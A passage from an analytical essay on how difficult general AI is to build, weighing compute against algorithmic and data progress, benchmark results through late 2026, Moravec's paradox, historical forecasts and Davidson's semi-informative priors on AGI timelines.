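Better training text may explain some of it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired model designs from different years with public text collections from different years, trained each combination from scratch, and tested it on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text helped as much as using 12 times as much computation, while switching to the newer designs helped only as much as using 3.7 times as much. Much of the improvement came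 from filtering web pages more carefully. That takes skill, but engineers can find better filters largely by trying them and testing the resulting models.

Another important idea was to train models to reason. A model writes out a long attempt at a problem whose answer a program can check, and reinforcement learning makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that early versions of this training improved results on three science and mathematics benchmarks as much as using about ten times the training computation would have. Sutton could fairly claim this as an example of his general methods, since the developers didn't have to write down how to solve the problems, but somebody still had to think of the training method and make it work.

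Nobody knows the total rate of progress precisely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher figure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a rate higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. *The least understood driver of AI progress* also notes that, at tenfold a year, training would have become a million times more efficient between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later, even though the two models have fairly similar designs. Better data and the growing value of a few old ideas could account for much of the gain.

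### Few ideas, or many?

With computation growing fivefold a year, it would take about three years and eight months to match the 352-fold part of these gains, and about five years to match the whole 3,360-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that computation itself grew by seven orders of magnitude over about a decade, while better methods contributed four. These figures largely support Sutton's argument.

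But the conversion understates the importance of ideas. Patel and Han argued that the main benefit of newer designs was to make very large training runs possible, because networks become unstable and run out of memory as they grow. An LSTM is especially hard to scale because it must finish processing one word before it starts on the next, so it cannot spread its work on a passage over thousands of chips as a transformer can. Developers therefore could not simply have trained an LSTM on 352 times as many chips instead.

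There may also be a long tail of small ideas. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that leading companies regularly find improvements worth a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10. Thirteen improvements of 1.2 would together give a factor of about ten if their effects multiplied fully. Companies keep many of these improvements secret, so experiments on published methods will miss them.

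The growing value of the transformer suggests a reason for the earlier decades of failure. On a small computer, such an idea looks like a modest improvement. Gundlach and colleagues noted that some methods could even make small models worse and large ones better. A researcher in 1995 might have had such an idea, tested it properly and thrown it away. This is speculation, but if that happened often, the long lack of progress reflects the computers of the time more than how deep an insight general intelligence requires.

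### Comparing training with a brain and with evolution

The largest published estimate for a training run is about 5 × 10^26 operations, for xAI's Grok 4. Its predecessor, Grok-3, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to exceed 10^26, in February 2025. Companies rarely publish such figures, so outsiders often have to estimate them from remarks about cost. Epoch AI puts Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 but labels the estimate speculative. Newer models may well have used more than Grok 4.

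Comparing this with a brain requires knowing the brain's speed and how long it runs. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right program. He considered 10^13 to 10^17 plausible and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 would be needed. In a 2020 report on forecasting AI, Ajeya Cotra multiplied 10^15 by a billion seconds, or about 32 years, to get 10^24 operations for a person growing up.

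The figures for evolution in the previous section were speeds for a simulation that lasts one year. A year has 365 × 24 × 60 × 60 = 31,536,000 seconds, so the speed of 10^34 operations per second gives the 3 × 10^41 operations mentioned there, and the highest speed, 10^44, gives

10^44 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 3 × 10^51 operations.

Cotra's own estimate for evolution was about 10^41. The table compares these totals with the training of Grok 4.

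| | Operations | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 years of a brain at 10^15 per second | 10^24 | 500 times less |
| 32 years of a brain at 10^17 per second | 10^26 | 5 times less |
| Training Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | |
| 32 years of a brain at 10^21 per second | 10^30 | 2,000 times more |
| Evolution, Cotra's estimate | 10^41 | 200 trillion times more |
| Evolution, with the simplest neuron models | 3 × 10^41 | 600 trillion times more |
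| Evolution, with the most detailed neuron models | 3 × 10^51 | 6 × 10^24 times more |

Training Grok 4 took as many operations as a brain performs in about 16,000 years, by Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing speed. On that estimate, today's developers have enough computation, and if their models still lack something that a ten-year-old has, the method or the data is at fault. If the brain instead performs 10^21 operations per second, no model has yet been trained with close to the computation a brain performs in childhood, and it is too early to blame the method.

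The comparison with evolution is more robust, because even a large error would leave an enormous gap. Engineers have built systems that write working software and hold a conversation, and they did it with less than a trillionth of the computation that a repeat of evolution would need. They clearly did not have to search the way evolution did. (The estimate for Grok 4 covers only the training of one model. It leaves out the experiments and failed attempts that came before, but these would have to be trillions of times larger to matter here.)

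The resources needed for a given ability are also falling. Stewart (2026) writes in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a fixed level of AI performance is dropping faster than prices did for any other transformative technology.

### Learning from what people wrote

However, the engineers had help that evolution didn't, because they could train models on human writing. A model that reads an astronomy textbook learns the orbits of the planets without centuries of observation. Human writing also contains arguments, corrections, recipes, and explanations, so it records much of the process of thinking as well as the results. Human brains had already done much of the work, and the 5 × 10^26 figure doesn't include any of it.

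A rough upper limit on that work is 10^35 operations, which is 200 million times the computation used to train Grok 4. About a hundred billion people have ever lived, and the limit assumes that each had 32 years of brain activity at 10^15 operations per second. Most of that activity was unrelated to anything people wrote down, so the thinking behind the text must have taken much less computation, but it could still have taken far more than the training run.

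Sutton doubts that language models are an example of his lesson. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Patel, he said that they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, as AlphaZero overtook its predecessor AlphaGo. AlphaZero played only against itself, without the human games of Go that AlphaGo had started from.

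AlphaZero reached great skill without human examples, but only in games with exact rules and a clear winner. Nobody has built a general intelligence that way, so we don't know how much computation it would take without human writing. The answer matters for judging how hard intelligence would be for a solver starting from nothing, though it may not matter in practice, since engineers are free to use existing writing.

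### How general the systems are in late 2026

Chollet designed a benchmark to test how well a system learns unfamiliar tasks. In the first version, ARC-AGI-1, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that the model of that name scored 97.5%.

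After a harder second version, the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to discover the aim as well as the rules. People can solve all of them. At release, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%. In July Claude Opus 5 reached about 30%, and in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

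On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9% with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The foundation got the lower score with a standard harness that treats every company's models alike. It got the higher one using features that OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long game. The lower score is the right one for comparing models, but the higher one is also informative because the features helped Astra much as taking notes might help a person, without telling it the rules. The features could also be added to Brooks's list of places where people had put their ingenuity.

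A rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in about half a year suggests that these games did not require decades of new insight. But developers knew what kind of test was coming and could train for it, so the rise is weaker evidence of generality than it looks. The foundation does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives models tasks that resemble work, most of them in software, and records how long skilled people need for each. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the figure published in May 2026 was at least 16 hours.

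METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its current task set has too few long tasks. A correction in March 2026 had already reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%. A model with a time horizon of 16 hours also fails half of the tasks of that length, and these tasks come with clearer instructions and easier checks than most jobs do, so the figure doesn't mean that the model can replace an employee for two days.

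Newer models have continued the trend on broader measures. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale. GPT-4 scored about 126 on it, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167. In November, *The Epoch Brief* reported a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

Such scores are only as reliable as the benchmarks that produce them. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming, consists of 500 real bugs in open-source software. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of them that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September. Remembering answers raises a model's score and faulty tests lower it, and one can't tell from the scores alone which effect is larger.

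### The case that the hard part remains

LeCun does not think large language models can lead to human-level intelligence (*For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, in the French magazine Alliancy, September 2026). He has long argued that machines need to learn how the physical world behaves and use what they learn to plan, and that text is a poor source of that knowledge.

Others list the abilities that AI systems lack, which usually include continual learning, the ability to keep learning while in use. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends, so what it works out with one customer is lost afterwards unless somebody saves it. Sutton emphasized this in the interview, arguing that every mammal learns from what happens to it, whereas a language model does not change when something unexpected happens. Patel objected that a model can notice a mistake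 in the middle of a problem and start again. This is a form of adaptation, but it lasts only as long as the text of the earlier attempt stays in the model's context.

Language models also learn from far more words than a person hears. Someone who listened to speech at 150 words a minute through every waking hour would hear about a billion words in twenty years. Developers train leading models on many trillions. The comparison is a little unfair, because a child also takes in a great deal of information through the eyes and starts with whatever evolution built in. Still, a person can often learn a new word or a card game from a few examples, and Brooks took this as a sign that something was missing from machine learning.

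Sutton also claimed that nothing in the usual training method makes a network generalise well. He said that when one does, researchers have fiddled with it until it did. Patel countered that earlier models couldn't do basic arithmetic reliably, while newer ones can solve a broad class of mathematics Olympiad problems. Sutton replied that nobody knows what the models had already seen, and that a problem with only one right answer doesn't test whether the learner chose a good way to generalise.

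Patel (2025) nevertheless shares some of the doubts. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he observed that companies were paying suppliers to build practice environments in which models learned to use a web browser or to make financial models in Excel. If the models were close to learning as people do, he argued, this would be pointless, because they could pick up such skills on the job. This is a good argument against the view that the models of 2025 already learned as people do. It is weaker against the view that more training of this kind will be enough, because a model that has practised thousands of skills may need very little practice for the next one.

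Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the worry that AI might need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow progress but not keep it from accelerating.

Roitblat's objection is that language models can repeat insights from their training data but cannot have new ones. One such insight is that 31 dominoes cannot cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. Each domino covers one square of each colour, but opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. A computer could try millions of arrangements, but this reasoning makes that unnecessary and works on a board of any even size.

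The mathematical results that OpenAI published in October 2026 count against that prediction. His point about tests is stronger. As with the chess programs that Chollet discussed, success on a test doesn't show what method a system used, and that method may work only for that test. The only remedy is to use tasks for which nobody could have built a special method in advance.

### Telling "not enough computation" from "not yet solved"

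If general intelligence is easy given enough computation, then training larger models on more data with the same method should keep improving performance on unfamiliar tasks until it matches people's. If important ideas are missing, some abilities should improve for a while and then level off, even with larger models and more data, until somebody has a new idea.

The record so far fits both accounts, because computation, data and methods have all improved together. To tell the accounts apart, a developer could train models of different sizes by exactly the same recipe, then test them all in the same harness on tasks that nobody had written when training ended. Researchers already run this kind of comparison on text prediction and find that performance improves smoothly with scale, but predicting text better does not necessarily make a model able to learn a job.

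One could test that ability directly by giving a model the job of a new clerk at a small shipping company. A clerk spends the first few weeks learning which customers pay late, which forms port officials actually read and whom to call when a container goes missing. Hardly any of this is written down. If a model can learn it from colleagues and from its own mistakes, and can still use it a month later, then continual learning and data efficiency are no longer missing abilities. If engineers have to build a practice environment for every such company, much of the generality still comes from the engineers.

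How models gain the abilities they lack will also matter. They might learn continually once they can process more text at once and have had more practice at taking notes, in which case Sutton and LeCun will have overestimated the obstacle. Or continual learning might require a design as different from the transformer as the transformer was from the LSTM. Even that would not make general intelligence extremely hard, because needing one more such idea is very different from needing twenty.

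## Comparison with other problems people have found hard

Nobody can count missing ideas in advance, but people have made similar guesses before, about which tasks would be hard for machines and how long it would take to fly or to generate power from nuclear fusion. In many cases, we now know how those guesses turned out.

### Moravec's paradox

Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, though hardly anyone can do it in their head. Drawing a box around each cat in a photograph is easy for people, but programs didn't match them at it until the 2010s. Erdil (2024) gave both examples in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* and wrote that a task's difficulty for people is at best weakly correlated with its difficulty for AI.

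Hans Moravec, the roboticist who compared machine intelligence to flight, had made a stronger claim in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He argued that reasoning "is not all that intrinsically difficult; it just seems so when we do it." He explained that evolution has had about a billion years to improve seeing and moving, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old and people are still bad at it.

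That sentence separates how hard a task is in itself from how hard it is for people. It also resembles the self-regard argument, except that it says people overrate the difficulty of reasoning because they are bad at it, not because they are vain. If Moravec was right, the fact that a mathematician finds proofs exhausting is better evidence about her brain than about how hard proofs are.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that people are least aware of what their minds do best. A man filling in a tax return notices every step, but he can't say how he recognises his sister. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in *The Language Instinct* (1994) that the main lesson of 35 years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". He expected machines to replace stock analysts before gardeners and cooks.

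Almost every child can learn unfamiliar tasks, and nobody can watch their own mind doing it. General intelligence is therefore not much like a tax return, and by Minsky's reasoning people should underestimate, rather than overestimate, how hard it is to build. Moravec's paradox suggests that researchers who were proud of their reasoning overestimated the difficulty of chess and algebra and underestimated the difficulty of everything else that a general intelligence needs.

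*On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes a 1998 passage in which Moravec compared computing to a flood. The flood had already covered the lowlands of arithmetic and reached the foothills of chess and theorem proving. He expected it to cover the mountain peaks, which included hand-eye coordination and social interaction, within another half century. He was too cautious about social interaction, since chatbots could hold a decent conversation well before any robot could tidy a kitchen.

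### A fair sample of tasks

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, January 2026) that nobody had tested the paradox. A test would involve collecting a sample of tasks, measuring how hard each is for people and for machines, and plotting the results. He said researchers had looked only at the tasks that interested them. The table shows some of his examples.

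| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | judging how bright a picture is, playing noughts and crosses | playing football |
| **Hard for people** | searching the web | predicting share prices, picking hit songs, reading undeciphered scripts |

Researchers rarely discuss noughts and crosses, because any programmer can solve it in an afternoon, or hit songs, because nobody makes progress on them. They discuss football because people can play it, which shows that it is possible, and web search because it is useful.

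Such a choice can produce the paradox even when difficulty for people is unrelated to difficulty for machines. Suppose there are 400 tasks, 100 in each cell of the table. Researchers discuss every task in the two cells where a task is easy for one group and hard for the other, but only ten tasks in each of the remaining cells. Of the 110 tasks they then know of that are easy for people, 100 are hard for machines.

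This is a good objection to the claim that easy and hard are reversed, but it doesn't affect Erdil's weaker claim, because there is no correlation at all in the example. Within a single field, though, human effort often predicts machine effort. METR's time horizons are useful only because AI models generally fail more often at software tasks that take skilled people longer.

Narayanan suggested that a better predictor of how hard a task is for machines is whether it has fixed rules and quick, reliable feedback. Programs in the 1970s could plan how to stack blocks, the sort of success Moravec had in mind when he called reasoning easy, but they failed outside the small settings they were built for. A chess program can play millions of games and get the result of each immediately, but nobody can grade millions of legal arguments that quickly and reliably.

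He also noted that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until around 2012, when programs suddenly got much better at recognising objects. The main scientific ideas were largely in place in the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out, and researchers mostly lacked fast enough hardware. People watching the failures couldn't easily have told that the problem was computing power.

### Chess and Hofstadter

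In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that there would never be a chess program that could beat every human player. He thought a program that good would have to be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game with the words "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

*Gödel, Escher, Bach* predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis judged that Deep Blue had thoroughly disproved this. The program played extraordinarily good moves but couldn't answer whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one. Davis was writing after Kasparov won their first match, which he credited to Kasparov's ability to step back from the game and find the machine's weakness. Deep Blue won the 1997 rematch without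 having that ability.

Hofstadter had good reason for his guess, because psychologists had found that strong chess players recognise familiar patterns on the board and examine few moves. He inferred that a machine would have to do the same. He was making the mistake Chollet described, which is to assume that a machine with a person's skill must have acquired it the way a person does.

He also had a motive, which he openly admitted. Melanie Mitchell, his former student, reports in her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence* that he told a group of Google engineers in 2014 that he was terrified intelligence and creativity would prove too easy to produce. A program that wrote music in the style of Chopin had already shaken him, especially after most of the teachers in an audience at a leading music school mistook its mazurka for one by Chopin. He said that if a small chip could do what Chopin did,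 it would destroy his sense of what humanity is about.

Douglas Hofstadter clearly wanted the mind to be difficult to reproduce, but he came to see it as less complex than he had imagined when he wrote his book. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* describes his energetic criticism of early language models. But in *Doug Hofstadter*, a 2023 interview with Amy Jo Kim, he rejected the view that everything chatbots write is meaningless. He reasoned that if their words have meaning then they have ideas, and if they have ideas then they are thinking to some degree. He also mentioned a chatbot's "proof" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which fails for 4.

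So a person can have a motive and still have some respect for evidence, though in this case it took more than forty years for the evidence to outweigh the motive. We can learn little from the chess story about how hard general intelligence is, because Hofstadter overestimated the difficulty of chess by thinking it required general intelligence, and it turned out not to.

### Research mathematics

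Mathematicians are in much the same position as the chess players were, though their problems are more varied. Epoch AI commissioned the FrontierMath problems from professional mathematicians, and the hardest, Tier 4, are each on the scale of a short research project. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

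The two scores come from slightly different tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A faulty answer key lowers everyone's score, so the true improvement was probably somewhat smaller than the difference between the two scores, though still very large.

FrontierMath problems have known answers, whereas the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open questions, some with prize money attached. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes most of the early help from language models on these questions as a kind of improved literature search, in which the models found published theorems that settled a question or could be combined to settle it. In at least two cases, though, a model constructed an original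 proof with little human input.

The results were more impressive by the summer of 2026. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported OpenAI's announcement on August 1 that the then unreleased Astra had made ten further advances, including solutions to three more Erdős problems. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of these problems, said that such models were dramatically changing mathematical research. The British mathematician Timothy Gowers described two occasions when GPT 5.6 Pro solved, on its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, he found this "very strange and not particularly pleasant", although he had predicted that computers would transform pure mathematics this century.

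Gowers's problems are better evidence than most, because he is known to have tried them. An Erdős problem can stay open for fifty years because everyone who worked on it failed, or because few people seriously tried. The mathematician Terence Tao said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that models were very good at searching long lists of problems for easy ones, and that their successes were scattered among "a big sea of unreported failures". His collaborator Javier Gómez-Serrano estimated that an expert might have needed a few months for each result in their joint paper. The team, who were not experts in many of the fields involved, got comparable results in a day or two each.

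Mathematics also fits Narayanan's explanation, since a computer can check many answers and some proofs automatically, so it is unsurprising that machines became good at it before they became good at running a shipping office. But the results do refute the idea that a task must be nearly out of reach for machines if only a few hundred people in the world can do it.

### Household robots

Physical work is the usual example of something easy for people but hard for machines. The Economist's *The Kamprad test* described two robots that took more than 20 minutes to assemble an IKEA chair, even though people had programmed them for that job. The article saw this as a sign of a fundamental problem that a bit more research would be unlikely to solve.

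Robots have since improved by learning from examples. The robotics company Physical Intelligence says its robot learned from about eight hours of data to turn a sock inside out. But the company did not think the robot could turn a dress shirt right side out and hang it up, because its gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve.

Housework is hard for robots partly because hands are hard to build, and even a person would struggle to fold a shirt in oven gloves. It is also hard because there is little data to learn from. People have written a great deal about what they think but have recorded very little of what their fingers do. Neither obstacle shows that a robot needs deep new ideas about learning. Nor is folding laundry necessary for general intelligence, since a woman who is paralysed from the neck down can't do it and can be as generally intelligent as anyone.

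Narayanan warned against assuming that robotics will stay hard, since computer vision looked just as hard until 2012. Companies tested self-driving cars on public roads for more than fifteen years, and he now considers the cars much safer than human drivers. Moravec's ordering of tasks by difficulty has held up better for kitchen work than for conversation, but it can't be used to predict how long kitchen work will stay hard for machines.

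### How long conjectures stay open

Whether seventy years of failure is a long time depends on how long hard problems usually take. Mathematical conjectures are useful for measuring this because people record when they were posed and when they were settled. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal describes how the research group AI Impacts collected the conjectures it could find on Wikipedia in 2014 and checked them again in 2020. The group used a standard statistical method that accounts for conjectures still open. Ignoring those would make the typical wait look too short.

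The results closely fit a curve with a half-life of 117 years, which means that half of the conjectures are still open 117 years after someone poses them. After 70 years, the share still open is

2^(−70/117) ≈ 0.66

or about two thirds. A notable conjecture that has lasted 70 years is therefore quite ordinary. On such a curve it is also no less likely to fall next year than one that somebody posed last week. The yearly chance is about 1 in 170 for both.

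Bergal lists several reasons for caution. Some conjectures may be famous because they were especially hard, which would make the typical wait for a solution look too long. Old conjectures may also be better remembered if somebody solved them, which would make it look too short. Finally, a conjecture is a single precise statement, while researchers can approach general intelligence gradually.

### Flight, fusion and proteins

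Engineering problems are a closer comparison. Wilbur Wright later said that in 1901, after a disappointing summer with a glider, he told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. That autumn the brothers built a small wind tunnel, found that some of the published figures they had relied on were wrong, and designed better wings. They flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903.

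Wilbur's remark fits the self-regard argument fairly well, because he was an able man who had just failed, and he judged the problem to be far harder than it was. But ordinary inference from his failure explains the remark equally well. Before the wind tunnel tests, he couldn't have known whether he had failed because flight was deeply mysterious or because a table of numbers was wrong.

Ten weeks before that first flight, the New York Times suggested in an editorial, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, that building a working flying machine might take mathematicians and mechanics one to ten million years. The writer guessed how long a bird would need to evolve wings and assumed that engineers would be much slower. Shulman and Bostrom were right to treat the comparison between evolution and engineers as needing its own support.

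Fusion, by contrast, has proved harder than it first looked. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. People already knew from the Sun and the hydrogen bomb that fusion works. In December 2022 an American laboratory finally got more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers had put into it, 3.15 megajoules against 2.05, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. No power station runs on fusion yet. A working example in nature, such as the Sun or the brain, doesn't guarantee that engineers will soon be able to reproduce it.

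Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into definite shapes. By about 1970 biologists had good evidence that the sequence of a chain determines its shape, but for fifty years nobody could reliably work out the shape from the sequence. The biologist Cyrus Levinthal had estimated that a chain could fold into about 10^300 shapes, far too many to search. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of about 92 out of 100 in the field's regular blind test. For many proteins, its predictions were comparable to laboratory measurements.

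Like the Ingenia theorem, Levinthal's number of possible protein shapes was not an obstacle, because real proteins have many patterns that a program can learn. But AlphaFold needed a lot of earlier human work. It learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, much as language models learned from text that people had spent centuries writing.

One can't average these cases, because people are more likely to remember a forecast that turned out to be wrong. Writers repeat Wilbur Wright's remark because he was proved wrong within three years, but nobody repeats the forecast of a physicist who may have said in 1955 that fusion power would take more than seventy years.

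### Seventy years without success

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had a rule for such cases that requires no examples at all. He asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. His rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and then takes the proportion of successes. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success at the next attempt is

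1/(n + 2)

AI research is usually dated from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If each year since then counts as one failed attempt, there have been 70, and Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/72 chance of success in the next year, or about 1.4%. The chance of at least one success in the next m years is m/(m + 71), which is 12% for ten years and 50% for 71 years, about as long as the field has existed.

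But a year of research in 1960 involved far fewer people than a year does now. Suppose that research effort has grown by 10% a year. The total effort to date then also grows by about 10% a year, and it doubles every

log 2 / log 1.1 ≈ 7.3 years

so half of all the work since 1956 falls in about the last seven years. The first twenty years account for less than 1% of it. Somebody who says that researchers have failed for seventy years is right about the calendar, but most of the attempts are recent.

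Laplace's rule, applied to small, equal portions of effort, gives a 50% chance of success by the time total effort has doubled again. That takes about seven years if effort keeps growing as it has, compared with 71 years in the earlier calculation. The same rule and history give answers that differ by a factor of ten, depending on what counts as an attempt.

A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* applies similar arithmetic to the people who wonder when AI will arrive. If their number grows exponentially until AI arrives, half of them live within one doubling time of its arrival, so a randomly chosen one should expect it soon. This argument again relies on the Self-Sampling Assumption, so it has the same problem of deciding whom to count, and everyone who reasoned this way in 1985 would have been wrong.

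### Davidson's repair

Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to do this properly. He asked how soon someone should expect AGI if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and had since heard only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had yet built AGI. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person and at no greater cost.

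He first showed that Laplace's rule is too optimistic. In 1956 it would have given AI a 50% chance of success within the first year and a 91% chance within ten years, which rises to 99% if one counts in months instead of years. These odds are unreasonably high for an ambitious research project, and the early optimism also makes the later estimates too high.

Davidson replaced the 50% with a lower starting figure. If the chance in the first year is 1/N, then after n years of failure his standard version gives

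1/(N + n)

for the next year. Laplace's rule is the case in which N is 2. The table shows what 64 years of failure, up to the end of 2020, do to different starting points.

| Chance in the first year | Chance for the next year after 64 failures | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/66 | 20% |
| 1/100 | 1/164 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 1/364 | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1064 | 1.5% |

To choose a starting point, he listed eleven great successes of science and technology, which had taken a median of 75 years. Because he had picked only successes, he discounted this to about 1/300, with 1/50 as an optimistic figure. The conjectures suggested 1/170. Technologies that transform society are so rare that the figure for any one of them should be below about 1/130. He considered all these arguments fairly weak, and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle.

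He then made a second estimate based on research effort instead of years, counting each 1% increase in the total research done so far as one attempt. He chose a percentage because he thought the amount of research required might be uncertain by several orders of magnitude. AI research had been growing by about 11% a year, faster than American research as a whole, and this raised his middle estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%. Counting computation in the same way raised it to about 15%. He combined the three estimates, assigned 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible, and arrived at an overall chance of 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

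One reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the method, called the method useless, arguing that there is no such thing as a clear first attempt with a sensible probability. The final number does depend mostly on a judgement, but the table is informative whatever one thinks of the 8%. Failure cut the yearly chance from 1/2 to 1/66 for someone who expected success at once, but by less than a fifth for someone who started at 1/300.

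Seventy years of failure would happen 49% of the time if the chance of success were 1 in 100 each year, and 93% of the time if it were 1 in 1000. The record favours the second figure by less than two to one, so it is weak evidence about whether the problem takes a century or a millennium. The opinion that general intelligence is extraordinarily hard must have some other basis.

Davidson acknowledged that his method leaves out any evidence of how close researchers are. That has become a serious omission. Continuing the calculation to the end of 2026, starting from 1/300, gives a 10/379, or 2.6%, chance of AGI by 2036. This is lower than the 2021 estimate because the method counts each year from 2021 to 2026 as another failure, even though machines learned to write software and solve Erdős problems during that time.

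### Did failure show that generality is a mistake?

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University, argued instead in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014) that anyone who had some confidence in general intelligence in 1956 should since have lowered it. He pointed out that AI researchers had thought in terms of general intelligence from the beginning and had constantly been frustrated. Machines had won at chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and cars could drive themselves, all without general intelligence.

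He was less interested in whether general intelligence is hard to build than in whether it is worth building. Suppose that a mind has social, spatial and scientific ability, each on a scale from 0 to 100, and that its power is the product of the three. Suppose also that the following minds take equal effort to build:

| Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
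| 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |

The specialist scores higher overall, even though multiplying the scores favours balance. If real abilities interfere with each other in this way, generality could greatly reduce performance, and engineers would do better to build narrow machines.

In the discussion that followed, a critic asked why, in that case, evolution had not filled the world with specialists. People learned chemical engineering and programming long before any animal evolved for those jobs, which suggests that it is a good design to learn generally and then specialise. Armstrong doubted that evolution was a good guide. He added that humans had needed a long time and each other's help to become powerful.

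Armstrong was right that the failures should lower confidence, though Davidson's table shows the reduction may be small. Armstrong's suspicion about specialists seemed more plausible in 2014 than it does now. Narrow designs such as AlphaFold are still the best for some purposes, but the same language models that solve mathematical problems also write software and draft letters, and they learned all of it largely from one kind of training.

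### Whether success has already arrived

All these calculations assume that nobody has built general intelligence yet, which some people dispute. Yampolskiy argued in 2021 that a single agent combining all existing programs would on average outperform any individual across all possible problems. It could translate hundreds of languages and win most games, which no person can do. This probably reflects the way performance is measured more than the agent's intelligence. The agent would have what Chollet meant by skill without intelligence, since people had to build or train each part.

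The systems of 2026 have a better claim, because a single model does much of this and can also handle some tasks that are new to it, such as the games in ARC-AGI-3. But AI as Normal Technology maintains that reasoning good enough to replace human experts in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research is still very much unsolved. Under Davidson's definition, a system must do virtually every cognitive task at no more than human cost, so a model that can't learn a clerk's job over several months does not qualify. Under the looser and more common definition, whether these systems qualify depends on how wide the range of tasks has to be and how well the system has to learn.

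If current systems count as general intelligence, it took about 70 years to build, slightly less than the median of Davidson's eleven successes. If it takes until 2056, it will have taken a century, and most of the conjectures on AI Impacts' curve would still be unsolved after that long.

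## What researchers have predicted, and how they erred

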